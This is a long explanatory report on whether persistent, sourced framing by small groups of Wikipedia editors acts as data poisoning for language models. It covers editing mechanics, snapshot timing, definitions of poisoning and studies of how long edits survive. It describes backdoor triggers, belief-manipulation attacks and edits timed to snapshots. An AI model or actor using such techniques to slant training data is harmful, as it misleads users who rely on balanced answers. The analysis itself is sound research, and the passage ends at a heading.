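# Persistent framing by small groups of Wikipedia contributors as a data poisoning risk for language models

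## How Wikipedia text is written and how it reaches a language model

Wikipedia is an online encyclopedia that volunteers write and maintain. Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger founded it in 2001, and the Wikimedia Foundation, an American nonprofit, hosts it. The English edition has more than 7 million articles and about 250,000 active editors (those who made at least one change in the past 30 days).

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They learn to do this from huge collections of existing text, which usually include Wikipedia, so people who edit the encyclopedia are also writing training data. Placing text in training data in order to change how a model behaves is known as data poisoning. The obvious worry is false or malicious text, but a few determined contributors could also slant an article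 in which every statement is true, by settling which facts it mentions, how prominently, in which words and from which sources. How much of this framing reaches a model depends on how Wikipedia's editors treat each other's text and on what developers do with the text afterwards.

### The life of a sentence

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles without an account. Changes go live at once, and other people check them afterwards. *HelloFresh* (2024), a language-model test built partly from real Wikipedia edits, reports around 7 million edits in January 2024. Editors reverted about 300,000 of them (some 4 percent), which means they removed the change by restoring an earlier version of the page.

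Every article has a talk page, where editors discuss the wording, and a history page, which lists all past versions. But much of the work happens without discussion. *Decoding revision mechanisms in Wikipedia* (Zhang, 2025) is a study of how sentences in climate-related articles changed over time. Zhang explains that editors can respond to the text as they find it, with no plan or division of labour.

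Stanford's *Inauthentic Editing* (2021) reconstructs the edits to two party leaders' articles before the 2020 provincial election in British Columbia. On September 22, a day after the election was called, a user with no earlier edits added a sentence to the article on Andrew Wilkinson, who led the BC Liberal Party. The user wrote that an old government appointment of Wilkinson's had been reported as an "obscene patronage appointment", and cited a printed newspaper from 2001. Someone without an account then put the quotation into the article's introduction, where more readers would see it. Another user, Noid19, replaced it with a quotation that praised the appointment but kept the newspaper reference. The researchers could not find the newspaper online, so other editors could not easily check which version was genuine, if either was.

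The first user restored the original. Another editor removed it and told everyone to settle the matter on the talk page. The two sides kept undoing each other's changes, which Wikipedians call an edit war. An administrator ended it by locking the article until November 1. The quotation was in the introduction at the time, so it stayed there.

Other editors notice changes like these through watchlists, which notify registered users of each change to articles they choose, and through a public feed of recent edits across the whole site. Experienced volunteers also use programs such as Huggle and Twinkle, which, according to *Challenges in Restructuring Community-based Moderation* (2024), attempt to detect and revert vandalism. On Wilkinson's article, a bot called ClueBot NG removed a crude insult within seconds. But nobody assigns volunteers to articles, and the main experienced editors who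 guarded the rival candidate's article were absent from Wilkinson's.

If editors cannot agree on the talk page, they can ask for outside opinions or open a "request for comment", which bots advertise to other editors, normally for 30 days. If the outcome is unclear, an uninvolved editor assesses it, giving more weight to the arguments than to the number of editors on each side. The last resort is the elected Arbitration Committee, which rules on editors' conduct but not on which view an article should adopt. Wikipedia therefore has no editor-in-chief who can hear an appeal about an article's framing.

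### The content rules

Editors argue these disputes in terms of three core policies: verifiability, neutral point of view, and a ban on publishing their own findings or conclusions ("no original research").

Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, readers must be able to check that a statement comes from a reliable published source. Quotations, and anything that other editors have challenged or are likely to challenge, need an inline citation to a source that directly supports them. Whoever adds or restores the text must supply the citation. Once an editor has supplied one in good faith, anyone who wants to remove the text must name a specific problem, such as an unreliable source or undue emphasis. Editors should not reject a source just because it is hard to access, so a print-only newspaper is acceptable in principle.

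Editors may agree to leave a verifiable fact out of an article, even if it has a citation, because it adds nothing. If text is disputed, the people who want to include it have to get other editors to agree.

Neutral point of view means that an article represents the significant published views on its subject fairly, proportionately and, as far as possible, without editorial bias. The sources themselves may be partisan. Wikipedians call this proportionality due weight. A view gets space according to its prominence in reliable sources, not its popularity among editors or the general public. An article can give undue weight through the level of detail, the amount of text, the placement of a statement or the statements next to it. For example, moving the patronage quotation into the introduction gave it more weight, even though its wording did not change.

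Enforcing these two rules takes very different amounts of effort. An editor can check a citation by reading the source, but needs a broad knowledge of the literature to judge whether an article gives a criticism too much space, and then has to persuade other editors. The usual remedy for bias is also milder, since Wikipedia's guidance discourages editors from deleting sourced text solely because it seems biased and encourages them to reword it or balance it with other sources.

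### Accounts, protection and the public record

Wikipedia editors' rights depend on their accounts. Edits made without logging in used to appear under the editor's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Since November 2025 the English Wikipedia has shown a temporary account name instead, as Bri, Soni and Oltrepier reported in *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends* (2025). According to Wikipedia's information page on user access levels, most registered accounts automatically become "autoconfirmed" after four days and ten edits, and can then create articles. After 30 days and 500 edits they become "extended confirmed".

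The English edition has a little over 800 administrators, who are volunteers selected by the community. They can delete pages, block accounts and restrict who may edit an article, but they have no more say over its content than anyone else. Bots are programs that edit from their own accounts after the community has approved the task. They make about 15 percent of all contributions, according to Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026), who studied almost 25 years of editing on the English Wikipedia.

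Administrators can restrict who edits an article, which is called page protection. Semi-protection keeps out unregistered and very new users, extended confirmed protection keeps out everyone with fewer than 500 edits, and full protection keeps out everyone except administrators. A milder form, pending changes, lets newcomers edit but hides their changes from general readers until a reviewer accepts them. These thresholds are based on an account's age and activity, so they stop passing vandals but do little against a patient contributor who has made 500 edits and wants to promote a point of view.

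The history page records every version of an article, with the time, the account and the editor's short summary. Anyone can compare two versions and restore the older one. Editors can misdescribe their changes in the summary, however. A sentence in Wilkinson's article said that his speech on renting "failed to acknowledge" the soaring rents that many tenants now had to pay. Noid19 deleted "failed to", which reversed the meaning, marked the edit as minor and described it as adding a citation. The history also links text to accounts rather than people. Only a few dozen trusted volunteers can look up the IP addresses behind registered accounts, for instance to check whether one person is running several.

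### From the page to the training corpus

Developers can collect Wikipedia text from the snapshots that Wikimedia publishes monthly for anyone to download. Each snapshot is a dated copy of all Wikipedia's pages. Developers can also collect the text from a web crawl, in which a program follows links across the internet and saves the pages it finds. A crawl picks up Wikipedia pages as readers see them, along with copies of the articles on other websites.

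Either way, the developer gets the article as it stood at one moment. A snapshot taken during the weeks when Wilkinson's article was locked would have contained the patronage quotation in the introduction, regardless of what editors did in November. The insult that ClueBot NG removed within seconds had almost no chance of being captured. If the timing is random, an edit that lasts three days has about a one in ten chance of appearing in a monthly snapshot, and an edit that lasts a month is nearly certain to appear in one.

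Developers then strip out formatting and menus, remove duplicate documents and discard pages that score badly on some measure of quality. They generally keep the article's prose but leave out its talk page and history, and often its footnotes, so the training text can include a disputed sentence without any record of the dispute. Finally, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each a number.

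### What training does with the text

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of adjustable numbers. Take the words "His speech failed to acknowledge". If the model gave "acknowledge" a low probability after "His speech failed to", its error on that token is large. The error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. The training program calculates, for each weight, in which direction a small change would have reduced the loss, and then moves all the weights slightly that way:

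new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

The gradient is the list of those directions and their strengths. In practice the program averages it over a large batch of unrelated texts before each step, so a single sentence changes the weights very little. Later texts with similar wording change the weights in the same direction, and texts that describe the subject differently counteract that change. The weights contain no separate entry for the sentence that someone could find and delete.

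Perplexity summarises how badly a model predicts a passage. For a passage of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens) )

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gives every token a probability of one in twenty has a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing blindly among twenty options each time. A perfect predictor would score 1. Low perplexity on a slanted paragraph means that the model finds the wording unsurprising. The model may have trained on that paragraph, or the phrases may simply be common.

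Training continues in further phases, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines midtraining as a phase between pretraining and post-training, typically on more specialised text such as code and mathematics. For the 7-billion-weight version of the open model Olmo 3, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining and 150 billion for the middle phases. A further 45 billion tokens went into post-training across the Olmo 3 family. Pretraining accounts for about 97 percent of all these tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes 100 billion of the middle-phase tokens as high-quality text, which the model's developers selected to improve particular abilities.

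Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes the steps for several open models. OLMo 2 went through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers; preference optimization, in which it learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one; and reinforcement learning, in which it is rewarded for answers that a program can check. The order varies between developers, and one version of Olmo 3 went straight from pretraining and midtraining to reinforcement learning. The post-training material may have little to do with Wikipedia, but it changes how the model answers, so it could make a framing that the model absorbed earlier more or less apparent.

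Some developers skip pretraining and build on a base model that another company has released, as *Multilinguality at the Edge* (2026) points out. They inherit whatever that model learned, possibly without knowing what was in its training corpus.

### Training and search

A chatbot can also draw on Wikipedia when someone asks a question. Its software runs a search and copies passages from the results into the model's input, where the model can use them to write its answer. This does not change the model's weights. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's paid data service, advises developers that a snapshot is usually fine for pretraining, but that a product that answers users' questions needs up-to-date text. It sells the up-to-date text, so it has an interest in that advice, but the technical distinction is sound.

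The difference matters most after a correction. Suppose editors had removed the patronage quotation in November 2020. A chatbot that searched Wikipedia in December would have found the corrected article, but a model trained on an October snapshot would have kept whatever effect the quotation had on it, if any, until its developer trained it again. Data poisoning through persistent framing concerns how Wikipedia text used in training affects the answers a model gives without looking up the article.

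Search makes that effect hard to see from the outside. If a chatbot opened its description of Wilkinson with patronage, the emphasis could come from an article it had just fetched, from a snapshot in its pretraining corpus, or from newspaper reports that Wikipedia's editors had relied on and the model was also trained on. A link beneath the answer identifies a page that the software fetched, but the model's weights still influence which facts from that page come first. Researchers can remove part of the ambiguity by switching search off. To remove more, they need to know what the model was trained on. That is possible for open models such as OLMo and Apertus, whose training data are public, but seldom for the commercial chatbots that most people use.

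## What persistent framing is and when it counts as poisoning

Framing is the choice of what to mention about a subject, how prominently, in which words and from which sources. Researchers who study news and politics have used the idea for decades. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) described how a writer selects certain aspects of a subject and then makes them salient, meaning easier to notice and remember. Writers can make a fact salient by placing it early, repeating it or attaching it to familiar ideas. The resulting text favours one account of what the problem is, who caused it, how to judge it or what to do about it. All articles frame their subjects to some degree because none can include everything, and writers may not realise they are doing it.

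Suppose reliable newspapers have reported the following facts about Pellworth Foods, a fictional company that makes ready meals. Pellworth opened in 1974 and employs 2,100 people. In 2016, when 20 percent of its eggs were cage-free, it promised to stop using eggs from caged hens by the end of 2025. By then, 71 percent of its eggs were cage-free. In 2019 a court fined it £240,000 for letting waste water into a river, and a year later it opened a £3 million treatment plant. In 2022 it won a national award for employers.

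A friendly editor could write:

> Pellworth Foods is a British maker of ready meals. It opened in 1974, employs 2,100 people and won a national award for employers in 2022. Between 2016 and 2025 it raised the share of cage-free eggs in its products from 20 to 71 percent. In 2020 Pellworth opened a £3 million water treatment plant. A court had fined it £240,000 the year before over a discharge into a river.

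A critical editor could use the same newspapers to write:

> Pellworth Foods is a British maker of ready meals. In 2019 a court fined it £240,000 for polluting a river. It later broke a promise to stop using eggs from caged hens.
>
> Pellworth made the promise in 2016. When the deadline passed at the end of 2025, 29 percent of its eggs still came from caged hens. The company opened in 1974 and employs 2,100 people.

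Every statement in both versions is true and sourced. The friendly version says Pellworth "raised" the percentage and leaves out the promise, so 71 percent looks like an achievement. The critical version says Pellworth "broke" the promise, leaves out the treatment plant and the award, and gives the egg figure as the 29 percent that remained. It also puts the fine in the lead section, the introduction at the top of the article.

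Neither version necessarily violates Wikipedia's neutrality policy. If most of the reliable coverage of Pellworth concerned the river, the critical version would be closer to what the policy requires. If the fine got only two paragraphs in a local newspaper, it would not belong in the lead.

Such choices can strongly affect human readers. Entman describes an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, one with a certain outcome and the other a gamble. When the certain outcome was described as 200 people being saved, 72 percent chose it, but only 22 percent did when the same outcome was described as 400 people dying. Entman also warns that a frame in a text does not guarantee an effect on the audience, because readers bring their own beliefs. Similarly, a slant in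 an article does not establish that a model trained on it has the same slant.

Some language researchers use "framing" more narrowly. In *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (2019), framing bias means subjective wording linked to a point of view, such as "pilfered from" instead of "based on". It was the most common kind of bias, at 57.7 percent, in the study's collection of sentences that Wikipedia editors had made more neutral. The collection excludes edits that added references, so an edit that restored the mention of Pellworth's treatment plant with a citation would not appear in it.

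Many studies have a similar gap. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025) points out that most quantitative research on Wikipedia's neutral point of view (NPOV) measures only tone, although due weight matters just as much and is often harder to assess. Four of the paper's five authors work for the Wikimedia Foundation.

### How it differs from other kinds of manipulation

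Framing is persistent if it stays in an article through many later revisions, either because its authors maintain it or because nobody objects. The table compares it with other ways of manipulating Wikipedia text that could end up in a training corpus.

| Kind of edit | Is the content true? | Does it need a trigger? | How long must it stay up? | Does it break a Wikipedia rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
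| Persistent framing | Yes, statement by statement | No | Through many revisions, often for months | Not necessarily |
| Vandalism | Often false or meaningless | No | Seconds, if the vandal only wants to annoy readers | Yes |
| Hoax | No | No | Until readers or a snapshot pick it up | Yes |
| Planted false fact | No, but the text around it may be | No | Until a snapshot or crawl picks it up | Yes |
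| Backdoor text | It may be true, false or gibberish | Yes | Until a snapshot or crawl picks it up | Almost always |
| Edit timed to a snapshot | It can be either | Not necessarily | Possibly only minutes | Depends on the content |

Wikipedians use the word "vandalism" only for deliberate attempts to obstruct or defeat the project's purpose. A good-faith effort to improve an article is not vandalism, even if it is misguided or disruptive. Wikipedia's page on avoiding the word "vandal" notes that the definition does not mention edits that push a point of view, and its page on cleaning up vandalism treats adding biased content as a content dispute, even when it violates the neutrality policy.

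Wikipedia's three-revert rule generally limits each editor to three reverts on a page within 24 hours. Undoing obvious vandalism is exempt, but undoing slant is not. Someone who wants to remove the critical version of Pellworth's article therefore has to persuade other people.

A hoax presents something invented as real. Wikipedia's page on obvious vandalism gives a celebrity pregnancy as an example. A planted false fact can be much smaller, such as a fine of £2.4 million where the newspaper reported £240,000. Both may fool a casual reader, but an editor can expose them by checking the source. Checking the sources of either Pellworth article would only confirm that its statements are true.

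*Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) describes backdoor attacks, in which an attacker adds text with a trigger to the training data. The model then produces the attacker's chosen output when the trigger appears in its input, and otherwise behaves normally. Persistent framing has no trigger, so if it affects a model at all, it does so when people ask ordinary questions about the subject.

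The attack that most resembles framing is belief manipulation. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tested it with pairs of competing companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. The researchers wrote short texts that favoured one company for reasons such as safety or cost, mixed them into the training data, and checked whether the model then assigned higher probability to sentences favouring that company. This attack needs no trigger, and the result is a preference rather than a strange output. But the researchers wrote their texts specifically for the attack, whereas persistent framing relies on facts that reliable sources have published and has to get past other editors.

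Timing concerns when an editor adds text, so an editor can combine it with any of the other methods. Someone who knows when Wikimedia will copy a page can insert text just before, and the copy will keep that text even if another editor removes it from the page an hour later. Persistent framing doesn't require knowing the schedule because it is on the page whenever anyone makes a copy.

### Three tests for poisoning

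Security researchers usually define poisoning by the attacker's intent. *Data Security in Large Language Models* refers to an adversary "intentionally manipulating" training data. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) distinguishes naturally bad data from data that someone has poisoned on purpose. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks on AI systems for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and leaves out flaws that cause failures without an adversary. It does not require the planted data to be false, and it includes "clean-label" poisoning, in which the attacker does not tamper with the labels on the training examples.

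An intent test should treat an edit as poisoning only if the editor made it to change a model and is also an adversary, meaning someone whose aim conflicts with what the developer or the model's users want. Without the second condition, the test would include a doctor who corrects a dosage on Wikipedia so that chatbots stop repeating the mistake, and nobody would call that an attack. Reasonable people will disagree about who counts as an adversary when the subject is politics or animal welfare.

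A concealment test would count an edit as poisoning if its author hid something that other editors were entitled to know, or broke one of the site's rules. Wikipedia's written rules and public record of edits would help in applying this test. But those rules exist to protect the encyclopedia, and they are a poor guide to how an edit affects a model. Whether an editor hides a client, for example, doesn't determine whether the article is fair or lopsided.

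Poisoning can also be judged by the damage it does, regardless of the author. *Security Analysis of ChatGPT* (2025) describes the core objective of poisoning as degrading the model's performance, and the means as "malicious or fabricated samples". If harm means lower accuracy, true statements about Pellworth will rarely qualify, although a model could draw false conclusions from them. If harm means a loss of balance, someone has to decide what a balanced answer would be. Johnson and colleagues stress that there is no neutral body of knowledge to compare Wikipedia with. Newspapers, textbooks and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* all differ from it in scope or purpose. A harm test also can't identify poisoning in advance, because someone has to train a model on the text and examine its answers first.

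### Volunteers with a cause

The Pro-Animal Wikipedians are volunteers who add sourced material about animal welfare to articles on restaurant chains, supermarkets, politicians and other subjects. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied how 125 of these edits influence language models. They describe the edits as "not adversarial injections" because the edits are factual and follow Wikipedia's policies, even though they "deliberately foreground animal welfare". The researchers have an interest in that description, since they disclose affiliations with animal welfare research organisations and Gnauck is listed as a member of the Pro-Animal Wikipedians.

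Their defence answers the concealment test well but does not address intent. The paper presents Wikipedia editing as a cheap way for advocacy groups to influence AI systems, and suggests that several hundred well-placed edits would strengthen the effect. It does not establish that the volunteers were thinking of models when they made the original 125 edits. If they were not, two identical paragraphs could get opposite verdicts under the intent test, depending on whether each was written before or after the volunteer read the study.

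Commenters objected to the plan on an online forum that carried a summary of the study. One argued that it conflicts with Wikipedia's purpose, which is to describe subjects neutrally using reliable sources, not to serve as a propaganda tool. A defender replied that the volunteers use reliable sources and follow the rules. Another critic thought that editing strategically was probably fine, but that forming a group to influence decisions on Wikipedia would break the site's rule against recruiting like-minded editors.

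That rule is part of Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy, which is mainly about people who use several accounts to pose as different editors. The policy also prohibits recruiting people to create an account or edit anonymously "in order to influence decisions on Wikipedia". Wikipedians call these recruits meatpuppets. When many new accounts express the same opinion in a discussion, other editors may give them less weight or disregard them.

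Another commenter replied that the rule concerns people who bring newcomers into a dispute to shout down the other side or sway a vote. On this reading, inviting people to join a constructive project is allowed, even if its topic is controversial. The policy's summary supports this reading, since it refers to recruiting people to support "your side of a debate".

However, a group can easily drift from one to the other. Under the same policy, closely connected users who edit the same articles or support each other in a dispute should disclose the connection and follow rules such as those on edit warring as if they were a single account. This poses little risk to volunteers who each add a paragraph and move on. But if another editor deletes a paragraph about Pellworth's hens and three of the volunteers restore it, they could be breaking these rules. The recruiting rule is therefore a bigger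 obstacle to keeping a framing in place than to adding it.

Whether the edits harm a model's balance depends partly on what the articles lacked before. The volunteers' defenders say the additions make articles more balanced by including a missing consideration. This could be true of every article and still leave the collection lopsided. If volunteers document broken promises about eggs at a hundred companies and nobody does the same for workplace injuries, the training text will associate those companies with hen welfare more than with worker safety. For much the same reason, Johnson and colleagues recommend assessing due weight across topic areas as well as within articles.

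### Hidden clients, strong views and shared outlooks

Unlike the open volunteer, a paid editor who hides the client clearly fails the concealment test, because Wikimedia's terms of use require people to disclose who is paying them to edit. But the client probably wants to impress customers, journalists or investors. Unless the contract also covers what chatbots will say, there is no intent to change a model, so on a strict reading this isn't poisoning. The edits may or may not do harm. Replacing Pellworth's critical article with the friendly one slants the Wikipedia entry, but correcting the amount of the fine improves it.

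A lone editor who is convinced that Pellworth is a disgrace might spend years looking after its article without ever thinking about AI. This person uses one account, hides nothing and cites every statement. Their editing is not poisoning under either the intent test or the concealment test, although the article may end up as slanted as one written by an advocacy group.

Johnson and colleagues warn researchers not to treat editing from a point of view as a violation of neutrality. Wikipedia relies on people with different views to correct each other, so the cumulative effect of their edits is what matters. They cite research in which slanted articles attracted editors with opposing views, the most biased contributors dropped out, and others moderated what they wrote. Groups with mixed political views also produced better articles.

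This is a reasonable defence of the lone editor, but it depends on other editors turning up, and for a fairly obscure food company they might not. Johnson and colleagues also advise researchers to measure trends rather than single moments, since an article may take time to settle, but a developer who trains on a snapshot gets only a single moment.

It gets harder still if most of the regular editors on a topic share an outlook. They don't need to recruit anyone or hide anything, and an outsider who objects will usually lose the argument on the talk page. *Framing War Across Languages* (Xia and Gomez-Zara, 2026) provides some evidence that communities of editors differ in outlook. The paper compares how 20 language editions of Wikipedia describe battles from 158 wars since 1900, scoring verbs by the power, agency and sentiment they convey. "Defeated", for example, gives its subject power,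 while "survived" suggests vulnerability.

When a language community had taken part in a war, its Wikipedia edition portrayed its own side and the enemy in systematically different ways. Some editions made their own side look more powerful, and others made it look less so. Descriptions of wars that did not involve the community were much more alike. The scores are rough because the researchers machine-translated all the articles into English before analysing the verbs. Still, the pattern suggests that editors can frame a subject differently under a similar neutrality rule, possibly without planning to.

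Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's co-founder, makes the stronger accusation that the site now presents one outlook as if it were neutral. One of his examples is the article on Yahweh, which he says treats the polytheistic origins of Israelite religion as settled and ignores religious Bible scholars who disagree. The obvious reply is that due weight depends on reliable sources and has never meant equal space for every view. But there is no fixed list of acceptable sources, so editors decide case by case what is reliable, and on many topics the same regulars make those decisions.

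A shared outlook does not count as poisoning under the intent and concealment tests. It could still unbalance a model more than any of the other cases, because it can affect every article on a topic and faces the least resistance.

The intent test, limited to people whose aims conflict with those of developers or users, fits the usual meaning of "poisoning" best. However, it excludes the secretly paid editor, whom many people would consider the most dishonest of the four. The label makes no difference to training, because the training program calculates the same gradient from a paragraph about Pellworth whether a volunteer, a consultant or an obsessive wrote it. Evidence about accidental slant therefore also helps to estimate what deliberate slant could do.

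### What would have to be true

Graf and colleagues estimate how likely planted text is to reach a training corpus by multiplying the probabilities of successive steps:

P(included) = P(attacker can post it) × P(crawler captures it) × P(filters keep it)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. For comments on web pages, the three estimates are 3.4, 71.9 and 5.5 percent, which multiply to about 0.13 percent. The figures for Wikipedia would be very different, since anyone can edit most articles. But the claim that a few contributors could change a model through persistent framing also depends on a series of steps, and it needs more of them. The chance that they all hold can't be higher than the chance of the least likely step. If each of seven steps had an 80 percent chance of holding once the previous ones did, all seven would hold about 21 percent of the time.

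The premises are:

1. Slanted but sourced text stays in Wikipedia articles long enough for snapshots or crawls to include it.
2. A few people can keep it there, or nobody else cares enough to change it.
3. Editors and automated tools usually fail to recognise it as manipulation.
4. Developers include the text in their training corpora, and their filtering leaves the framing intact.
5. There is enough of it to change a model, despite everything else in the corpus.
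6. Models absorb slant from ordinary, true prose as well as from text designed to plant a behaviour, and the slant remains after post-training.
7. The edits themselves make a difference. Without them the model would have given different answers, even though it would still have learned from the newspapers that the editors cited.

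## How long edits survive

A slanted sentence can reach a model only if it is in the article when someone copies the page. Researchers have measured how quickly Wikipedia's editors remove vandalism, hoaxes and outdated citations, and have followed ordinary sentences through years of revisions. None of these studies measured how long slant itself survives, but they show that editors remove some kinds of text within minutes and leave others in place for years. Slanted but sourced text has more in common with the text they leave.

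### How researchers measure survival

The quickest method classifies each edit as reverted or not by looking for identity reverts. A program compares each version of an article with all the earlier ones. If version 9 is identical to version 6, someone has undone the edits that produced versions 7 and 8.

Halfaker, Kittur and colleagues (2009), in *A Jury of Your Peers*, followed individual words instead. They counted how many later revisions each word survived, because everyone who edits an article has an opportunity to remove it. They preferred revisions to days, since a poor sentence can last for months in an article that hardly anyone edits. For an edit that added N words, the score is

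word persistence = (1/N) × Σ log(number of revisions each word survived)

The logarithm reduces the advantage of words that someone added early in an article's life, which have more revisions ahead of them.

Adler and de Alfaro, who designed a reputation system for Wikipedia's editors in 2007, asked how much of an edit later editors keep. Yardım, Kristof and colleagues (2018), in *Can Who-Edits-What Predict Edit Survival?*, essentially follow their approach and write the quality of edit k, judged ℓ edits later, as

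q(k | ℓ) = 1/2 + [ d(v(k−1), v(k+ℓ)) − d(v(k), v(k+ℓ)) ] / [ 2 × d(v(k−1), v(k)) ]

Here v(k−1) is the article just before the edit, v(k) is the article just after it, and v(k+ℓ) is the version ℓ revisions later. The distance d is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one version into another. An edit scores 1 if the later version keeps all of it and 0 if someone has undone it completely. Yardım and colleagues average the score over the next ten revisions, or fewer if the article has not had ten. They also merge consecutive edits by the same person, so that a person's later edits don't count as approval of their earlier ones.

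Another measure, persistent token revisions, counts how many of an edit's new tokens remain in each of the next few versions and adds up the counts. In this research, a token is a word, a punctuation mark or a piece of formatting code. *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (Tran, Hill and colleagues, 2019) used a window of seven revisions. The total depends on how much someone wrote as well as how long it lasted. Edits by established accounts averaged 836, but the yearly medians were between 10 and 40, so a few large contributions account for most of the average.

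*TokTrack* (Flöck, Erdogan and Acosta, 2017) provides the most detailed record. It covers every token written in the English Wikipedia's existing articles up to October 2016, about 13.5 billion, and lists the revision that introduced each token and every revision that deleted or restored it. About 7.7 billion tokens, or 57 percent, were still in the articles in October 2016.

### Ten words through eight versions

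Suppose Asha adds this ten-word sentence to the article on Pellworth Foods, the fictional maker of ready meals: "Pellworth broke its promise to stop buying eggs from cages." Seven more revisions follow, each by a different person.

| Version | What happens | How many of Asha's words are there | Quality of Asha's edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asha adds the sentence | 10 | |
| 2 | Ben corrects a date elsewhere in the article | 10 | 1 |
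| 3 | Carla deletes the sentence | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Dev restores version 2 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | Elena changes "broke" to "dropped" and "promise" to "pledge" | 8 | 0.9 |
| 6 to 8 | Three people edit other paragraphs | 8 | 0.9 |

A search for identity reverts misses Carla's deletion because version 3 still contains Ben's corrected date and so matches no earlier version. The search marks Carla's edit as reverted, because version 4 is identical to version 2, but counts Asha's edit as never reverted.

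Eight of Asha's ten words appear in six of the seven later versions, and the other two, "broke" and "promise", appear in two. This gives 8 × 6 + 2 × 2 = 52 persistent token revisions out of a possible 70, so her words survived 5.2 revisions on average. Averaging the natural logarithms of the counts instead gives a word persistence score of 1.57.

If each whole word counts as one change, Asha's edit was ten changes. Version 5 is 11 changes away from the article before her edit (her ten words plus Ben's date) and three away from the article after it (two replaced words plus the date). Its quality score is therefore 1/2 + (11 − 3)/20 = 0.9. The average score over all seven later versions is 0.8.

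TokTrack's record for the word "broke" would be: introduced in version 1, deleted in 3, restored in 4, deleted in 5.

### What the measures miss

Elena's sentence is as critical of Pellworth as Asha's, but every measure that counts words records a partial loss. If she had instead changed "broke" to "kept", nine of the ten words would have survived, but the sentence would have meant the opposite. Noid19 reversed the meaning of a sentence in the article on Andrew Wilkinson in a similar way, by deleting "failed to" and leaving the rest alone.

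Scores based on surviving words can also miss changes in placement. If someone moves a fine from the introduction to the last paragraph, the words survive but lose much of their emphasis. Some programs make the opposite mistake and treat moved text as deleted and rewritten. A current tool from Community Data Science has a slower method that handles moves better. None of these scores counts facts that an editor decided not to mention. If someone removes the mention of Pellworth's water treatment plant, the framing changes, but there are no added words to track. Flöck and colleagues list the longevity of deletions among the questions they left open.

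Halfaker and colleagues treat the survival of words as a sign of quality, and they have some evidence. When the editors active on an article had word persistence one standard deviation higher, its official quality rating rose by a tenth of a grade more over six months. But the researchers acknowledge that their count assumes every word has the same chance of review during each edit. Somebody who fixes a comma in the final paragraph may never look at the introduction. A sentence can therefore survive because editors agree with it or because nobody has read it. The default settings of mwpersistence, a program for computing these scores, include thresholds of five later revisions and 14 days, which a sentence in a neglected article could meet without anyone reading it carefully.

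Counting only identity reverts also misses a good deal of conflict. Halfaker and colleagues relied on an earlier estimate that identity reverts account for 94 percent of all reverts. Flöck and colleagues used word-level histories and found that 14.8 percent of revisions completely undid someone else's edit, but a search for identical versions found only 8.9 percent. Another half of all revisions partly undid someone's work. Most of those were probably routine updates, but a dispute over framing could also consist largely of partial changes. A low revert rate is therefore weak evidence that editors accept an article's slant.

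### Vandalism and hoaxes

In 2009 the Wikipedia editor Aetheling published a small vandalism study in The Signpost, the site's community newspaper. Aetheling searched the histories of 100 random articles for the latest clear case of vandalism in each, and measured how long it took to be corrected. Editors had corrected 23 of the 25 cases found, in a median time of four minutes. The other two were still there when Aetheling found them, and including them raises the median to five minutes.

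The average is much less informative, because one of the 23 corrected cases lasted 106 days and raises it to more than five days. Aetheling concluded that the distribution has such a long tail that its mean is infinite, and estimated that 10 percent of vandalism lasts for months or years. That estimate depends on very few cases, since only one of the corrected cases lasted longer than ten days.

Readers of the study found other weaknesses. Sampling random articles rather than random acts of vandalism gives too much weight to pages that vandals seldom visit, where corrections are probably slower. But counting only the latest case on each page misses older, subtler damage that may still be there. Larger studies support the study's general findings. The Signpost's *Vandalism study* (2007) reports an estimate that a typical page view had a 0.37 percent chance of showing a damaged article. Halfaker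 and colleagues cite a finding that editors repaired 42 percent of vandalism within one view and 70 percent within ten.

Hoaxes are better disguised. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) examined 21,218 whole articles that editors had flagged as hoaxes and then deleted. Trusted editors have checked, or "patrolled", new articles since November 2007. Editors flagged 90 percent of the hoaxes within an hour of this check, 92 percent within a day and 96 percent within a month. The 4 percent that lasted longer were nearly certain to end up in a monthly snapshot, and about 1 percent of all the hoaxes lasted more than a year. One famous hoax, an elaborate article on an invented war called the Bicholim conflict, held Wikipedia's "good article" rating for half a decade.

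A hoax that survives its first day is much more likely to last. About 8 percent of hoaxes survived a day and about 4 percent survived a month, so one that had lasted a day had roughly a 50 percent chance of lasting another month. Its chance of lasting another year was 18 percent, compared with 1 percent for a new hoax. These figures exclude any undiscovered hoaxes, so the share that survives for a long time is probably higher.

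Age itself may protect text, if editors assume that somebody has already checked it. Even without that protection, text that has lasted longer would have better odds of remaining. If nine out of ten hoaxes are clumsy and patrollers catch them within the hour, those left after a day are the skilful ones, which were likely to survive from the start. A slanted paragraph with accurate citations would resemble the skilful hoaxes as soon as it was added, because it contains nothing false for a patroller to find. Patrollers may not even see it, since they check new articles and most slanted paragraphs would go into existing ones. Kumar and colleagues could not study false facts inserted into genuine articles, because Wikipedia has no way to tag a single fact as a hoax.

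### Sentences about climate change

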